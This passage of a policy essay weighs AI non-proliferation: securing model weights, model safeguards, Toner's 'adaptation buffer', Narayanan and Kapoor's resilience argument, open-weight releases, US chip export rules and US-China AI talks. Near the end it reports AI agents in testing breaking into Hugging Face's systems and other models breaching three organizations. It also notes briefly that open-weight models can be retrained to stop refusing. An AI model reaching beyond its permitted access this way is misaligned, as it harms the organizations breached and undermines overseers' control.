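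The second measure is to guard a model's *weights*, its trained parameters, the way governments guard weapons secrets. Companies would vet their staff, isolate the computers that hold the weights and limit who can copy them. The nuclear precedent is discouraging, since Khan left the Netherlands with centrifuge designs despite an agreement to keep the research secret. Stolen weights would also be more useful than stolen designs, because Pakistan needed years and a large plant to enrich uranium using Khan's designs, whereas someone who steals a model needs only enough chips to run it. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Since the owner still has the original, they may not notice the theft.

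Even so, protecting weights is probably the easiest of the three measures to justify. A company has far fewer places to guard than a government trying to track millions of chips, and better security doesn't reduce legitimate users' access.

Finally, developers would build safeguards into the models. They can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its answers, and require users to identify themselves before it helps with sensitive biology. These safeguards are harder to get right than screening DNA orders, because a developer has to guess someone's purpose from a conversation, and vaccine researchers ask many of the same questions as attackers. Safeguards are also much weaker in an open-weight model, because a user who has downloaded it can train it to stop refusing and run it without the filters.

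### Toner's objection

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and a former member of OpenAI's board, accepts most of this argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some groups will attempt them and that society is not ready, but she disputes that strict non-proliferation is the only way to manage the danger.

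Toner distinguishes between controlling the most advanced models and controlling a fixed level of ability. The most advanced models need computing clusters that may contain hundreds of thousands of chips, so governments can hope to limit who builds them. But a government worried about smallpox has to control every model that could help a novice make it. Toner says a task that once needed a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later.

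She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept falling. At first, governments would only have to watch mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective.

Toner therefore wants to use the *adaptation buffer*, her term for the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already proposed reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread to a given extent. They argued that restricting AI becomes harder as more companies learn to develop it, and that restrictions also block beneficial uses.

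Governments could use the buffer to help power companies fix their software, plan for recovery from large cyberattacks, stockpile protective equipment and get better at detecting outbreaks. Toner offers these as examples, since she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. She also wants companies to keep testing whether their models help people make weapons, so that governments know what is coming in time to prepare. In early 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Toner took this to mean that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

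She supports limited delays, such as keeping the newest models private for months or years, because they lengthen the buffer. In her experience, many people who call for non-proliferation want something similar when pressed, such as delaying open releases by a year or two. She disagrees more with *Superintelligence Strategy*, which she reads as a proposal to deny access indefinitely.

The main weakness of Toner's plan is that the buffer may be too short. Open-weight models seem to trail the best closed ones by roughly four to eight months. The US government took eighteen months just to write its latest policy on screening DNA orders, long enough for open-weight models to catch up at least twice. An attacker still has to find materials and learn to handle them, so the useful buffer is longer than the gap between models, especially in biology. Toner acknowledges that it may still be too short,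 and says she would not be optimistic about our chances if several new threats arrived within a few years.

Denying others a dangerous AI capability delays its spread, but a government that has not used the delay to prepare will be no safer when it ends, which weakens the case for relying on denial. The two sides disagree most about what governments should do after a year or two, when keeping the capability scarce would require watching many more people.

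### Concentration and resilience

Toner mostly argues that denial will fail. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that denial could also make society less safe. They expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, and worry more about how people use AI than about it escaping control.

If governments let only a few companies build powerful models, many other products will depend on those models, and an attacker who finds a flaw in one model can exploit it in every product built on it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the 2000s, when computer worms spread quickly because so many people used Microsoft Windows. Restrictions would also leave fewer outside researchers with the access they need to study safety. A government that relied on keeping models scarce would be poorly prepared if someone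 leaked a model or found a cheaper way to train one.

The Windows comparison supports part of their case, because a widely used product can expose all its users to the same flaw. But Windows became dominant without any policy of non-proliferation, and a popular open-weight model could create the same problem. Several large companies already compete to build the best models, so restrictions would not necessarily leave just one. The argument about surprise is stronger. The 2017 attacks on British hospitals, for instance, spread with a hacking tool that had leaked from the NSA. Microsoft had published a fix months earlier, but many hospitals had not installed it.

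Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to put defences where an attack would do its damage. They argue that an AI-assisted biological attack needs the same materials and equipment as any other, so controls on these would work with or without AI involvement. This is true for some steps of an attack, but AI could still increase the number of people who get far enough to look for gaps in those controls.

They think that in computer security, automated tools for finding flaws tend to favor defenders, who know their own systems best. In their follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they note that such tools have been freely available for years and are now a standard part of defense. They also acknowledge that, for a time in the early internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended, so finding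 a flaw helps them only if somebody has the time and money to fix it.

Kapoor and Narayanan's follow-up answers the journalist Derek Thompson, who shares much of their view of AI's economic effects but is more worried about its dangers. Thompson argues that AI develops abilities that even its makers did not foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary restrictions on what companies sell. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that such restrictions tend to grow. A government that wanted to keep an ability scarce might begin by restricting chips, then ban open-weight models, then require its approval for every release. They ask supporters of such restrictions where they would stop, and cite the fight over encryption in the 1990s as a warning.

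Thompson's point is a stronger objection to a policy of resilience than Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, because people cannot prepare for a capability that nobody has foreseen. A short delay for testing would help, and they accept that some testing before release could give defenders time.

They also explain why governments may choose denial anyway. A president can restrict a few companies with an order, while resilience, the policy they prefer, requires laws, money and cooperation among many agencies. They concede that the American government is bad at such cooperation, so their policy depends on the government getting better at it.

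Their advice also depends on which danger is greater. They accept that promoting open models could help create a superintelligent AI that nobody controls, if such an AI is possible. But they consider that risk speculative, and they want governments to promote competition cautiously and be ready to change course.

### Open-weight models

A hospital or a university in a poor country can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending its data abroad, and no foreign company can cut it off. Open models also put pressure on the prices of closed ones and let outside researchers examine how a model works. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that closed models have the advantage of letting a company watch how people use them.

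Opponents answer that the developer can't withdraw the copies if researchers discover a dangerous ability six months later. Defenders often reply that critics should count only the *marginal risk*, meaning how much a new model adds to what an attacker could already do with search engines and older models. This is the right comparison for judging a single release, but it can miss cumulative risk, since twenty releases could each add very little to the one before and together add a great deal.

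The most practical objection to a ban is that other countries would keep releasing models. Chinese companies make some of the best open-weight models, so an American ban on American releases would mostly change where users get them. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) reports that Chinese developers fear Washington will restrict their open models too. Such a restriction could keep Chinese models out of American companies, but it would hardly stop a terrorist from downloading one elsewhere. The MTCR had the same problem with drones once China began to sell them. A shared testing period before release would be easier to agree on than a ban, though it would still need China's participation.

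### American chip controls

The United States has done the most on the first of the three measures. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but it has repeatedly changed the limits and reversed its decisions about which chips China may buy.

| Date | American decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts chips that exceed limits on both computing speed and the speed of their connections |
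| October 2023 | Drops the connection test and tightens the limits on computing performance |
| January 2025 | Publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, with licences for chips worldwide and for some model weights |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for China, and relents that summer |
| December 2025 | Agrees to let Nvidia sell China the faster H200 |
| November 2026 | Restricts data centres abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies |

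Nvidia responded to the 2022 rule by selling China chips whose connections were just slow enough to fall outside the limits. A Chinese drone maker had similarly kept its advertised payload just under the MTCR's limit.

President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule came closest to the plan in *Superintelligence Strategy*. It gave eighteen close partners easy access to chips, limited sales to most other countries, and required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rescission also removed the control on model weights.

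The November rule responds to a gap in the original controls, which covered chip shipments but not computing power that a Chinese company rented abroad. Singh cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that such rentals could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will give companies based in China or other restricted countries more than a certain amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that this equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The rule therefore restricts large projects but still allows substantial smaller ones. A company that rented 750 of these chips and ran them at 30% of full speed could do the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3.2 in about seven months.

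The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre that already has the chips needs American permission if it later starts renting restricted amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Exporters have to keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers. Checking ownership is harder than tracking where chips were shipped, and a buyer can try to hide its ownership through a chain of companies.

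Toner said on the *80,000 Hours* podcast that American policymakers had never agreed on what the chip controls were for. By her distinction, the controls make most sense as a way to limit how many countries can train the most advanced models. They do little about terrorists, who could do damage with a few chips and a model somebody else trained. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise call the controls modest and acceptable in principle, but ineffective at keeping dangerous capabilities scarce.

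It is hard to tell how much the controls have slowed China. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders, which suggests the controls have had little effect. But some of them rented American chips abroad and may have used smuggled ones, so their progress doesn't show what well-enforced controls would do. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to develop its own chips, and that it was probably many years behind. As with India's rocket engines, a control can encourage a domestic industry and still cause a long delay.

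### The countries that face denial

China regards the chip controls as a way to hold back its development, and it made the same complaint in its UN resolutions on peaceful uses. After the November rule, its commerce ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" and threatened countermeasures, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Bessent gave the complaint some support when he said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. That is a reason to keep China behind whether or not it misuses a particular chip. But the United States also has reason to worry about the Chinese military, and an exporter can't separate a chip's civilian users from its military ones once the chip is in China.

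Developing countries have mostly asked for access to AI. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a non-binding Chinese resolution on helping them build their AI capacity. It called for an open and non-discriminatory business environment, and the United States supported it despite its own chip export controls. International summits have shifted in the same direction. The first, hosted by Britain in 2023, was called the AI Safety Summit. India hosted the 2026 meeting as the AI Impact Summit and devoted much of it to sharing the benefits of AI.

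Unlike the nuclear, chemical and biological treaties, the chip controls contain no promise of access for peaceful purposes, so a country's access depends on its relations with the United States. The United Arab Emirates, for example, now needs licences except for deals between companies that the United States has approved in advance. Brazil and Malaysia had no vote on the November rule. If governments want a broad agreement on dangerous AI, they will probably have to offer countries like these something in return, such as monitored computing power.

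### The American and Chinese talks

On 25 September 2026, after President Xi Jinping visited Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the Americans write "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese write "AI". The channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, since a hotline can help two governments avoid a war caused by misunderstanding but doesn't limit their weapons.

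On 10 November, Bessent said that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing models before release. He warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department announced the chip rule, which took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. In Shenzhen, Xi said that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

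Bessent announced the next day that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He sometimes said this covered any military decision and sometimes said it covered the launch of a major operation. The narrower version would allow a drone to choose its own targets once a commander had started the operation. Even that version goes further than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but it includes no means of checking compliance.

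These talks do not commit either country to slow its AI development or to keep models from third parties. Sharing tests could help the two governments keep models from third parties, since both would learn sooner which abilities were about to spread. Trump also said that week that the United States might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

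### Meselson's argument today

Like Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, Meselson wanted to keep mass destruction expensive. But he asked the United States to give up its own biological weapons, whereas supporters of AI denial mostly want the leading countries to keep developing the technology while stopping others from getting it.

Lederberg's point that a leader's research helps its followers applies even better to AI than to biological weapons. He expected military secrets to take years to leak, but open-weight AI developers catch up in months. A government worried only about spread would therefore have a good reason to slow its own companies down.

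AI models can also cause harm without spreading to malicious users. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, according to OpenAI's later technical report. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests. Neither tracking AI chips nor guarding weights against thieves would have prevented these incidents, because nobody had stolen the models or given them to a terrorist. Lederberg similarly worried about germs escaping from a well-run laboratory.

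Meselson's argument fails for AI mainly because the leading countries want the technology. In 1969 even the generals barely defended germ weapons, whereas AI offers wealth as well as military power. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and China is spending heavily to make its own chips. Neither government has a substitute that would let it give up AI, as the hydrogen bomb let the United States give up germ weapons.

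The argument could still apply to particular abilities. A company can sell a model that writes software and answers letters without teaching it how to make a virus more contagious. It could leave the relevant research out of the training data, or try to remove the ability afterwards, and would probably lose little business. Narayanan and Kapoor include removing such abilities among the non-proliferation measures they oppose, with limited exceptions. The same knowledge helps people develop vaccines, so the harm to that work would depend on how narrowly a developer could remove it. The approach is much less promising for hacking, because a programmer has to find a flaw before fixing it, and the leading states want that ability for their own spies and armed forces.
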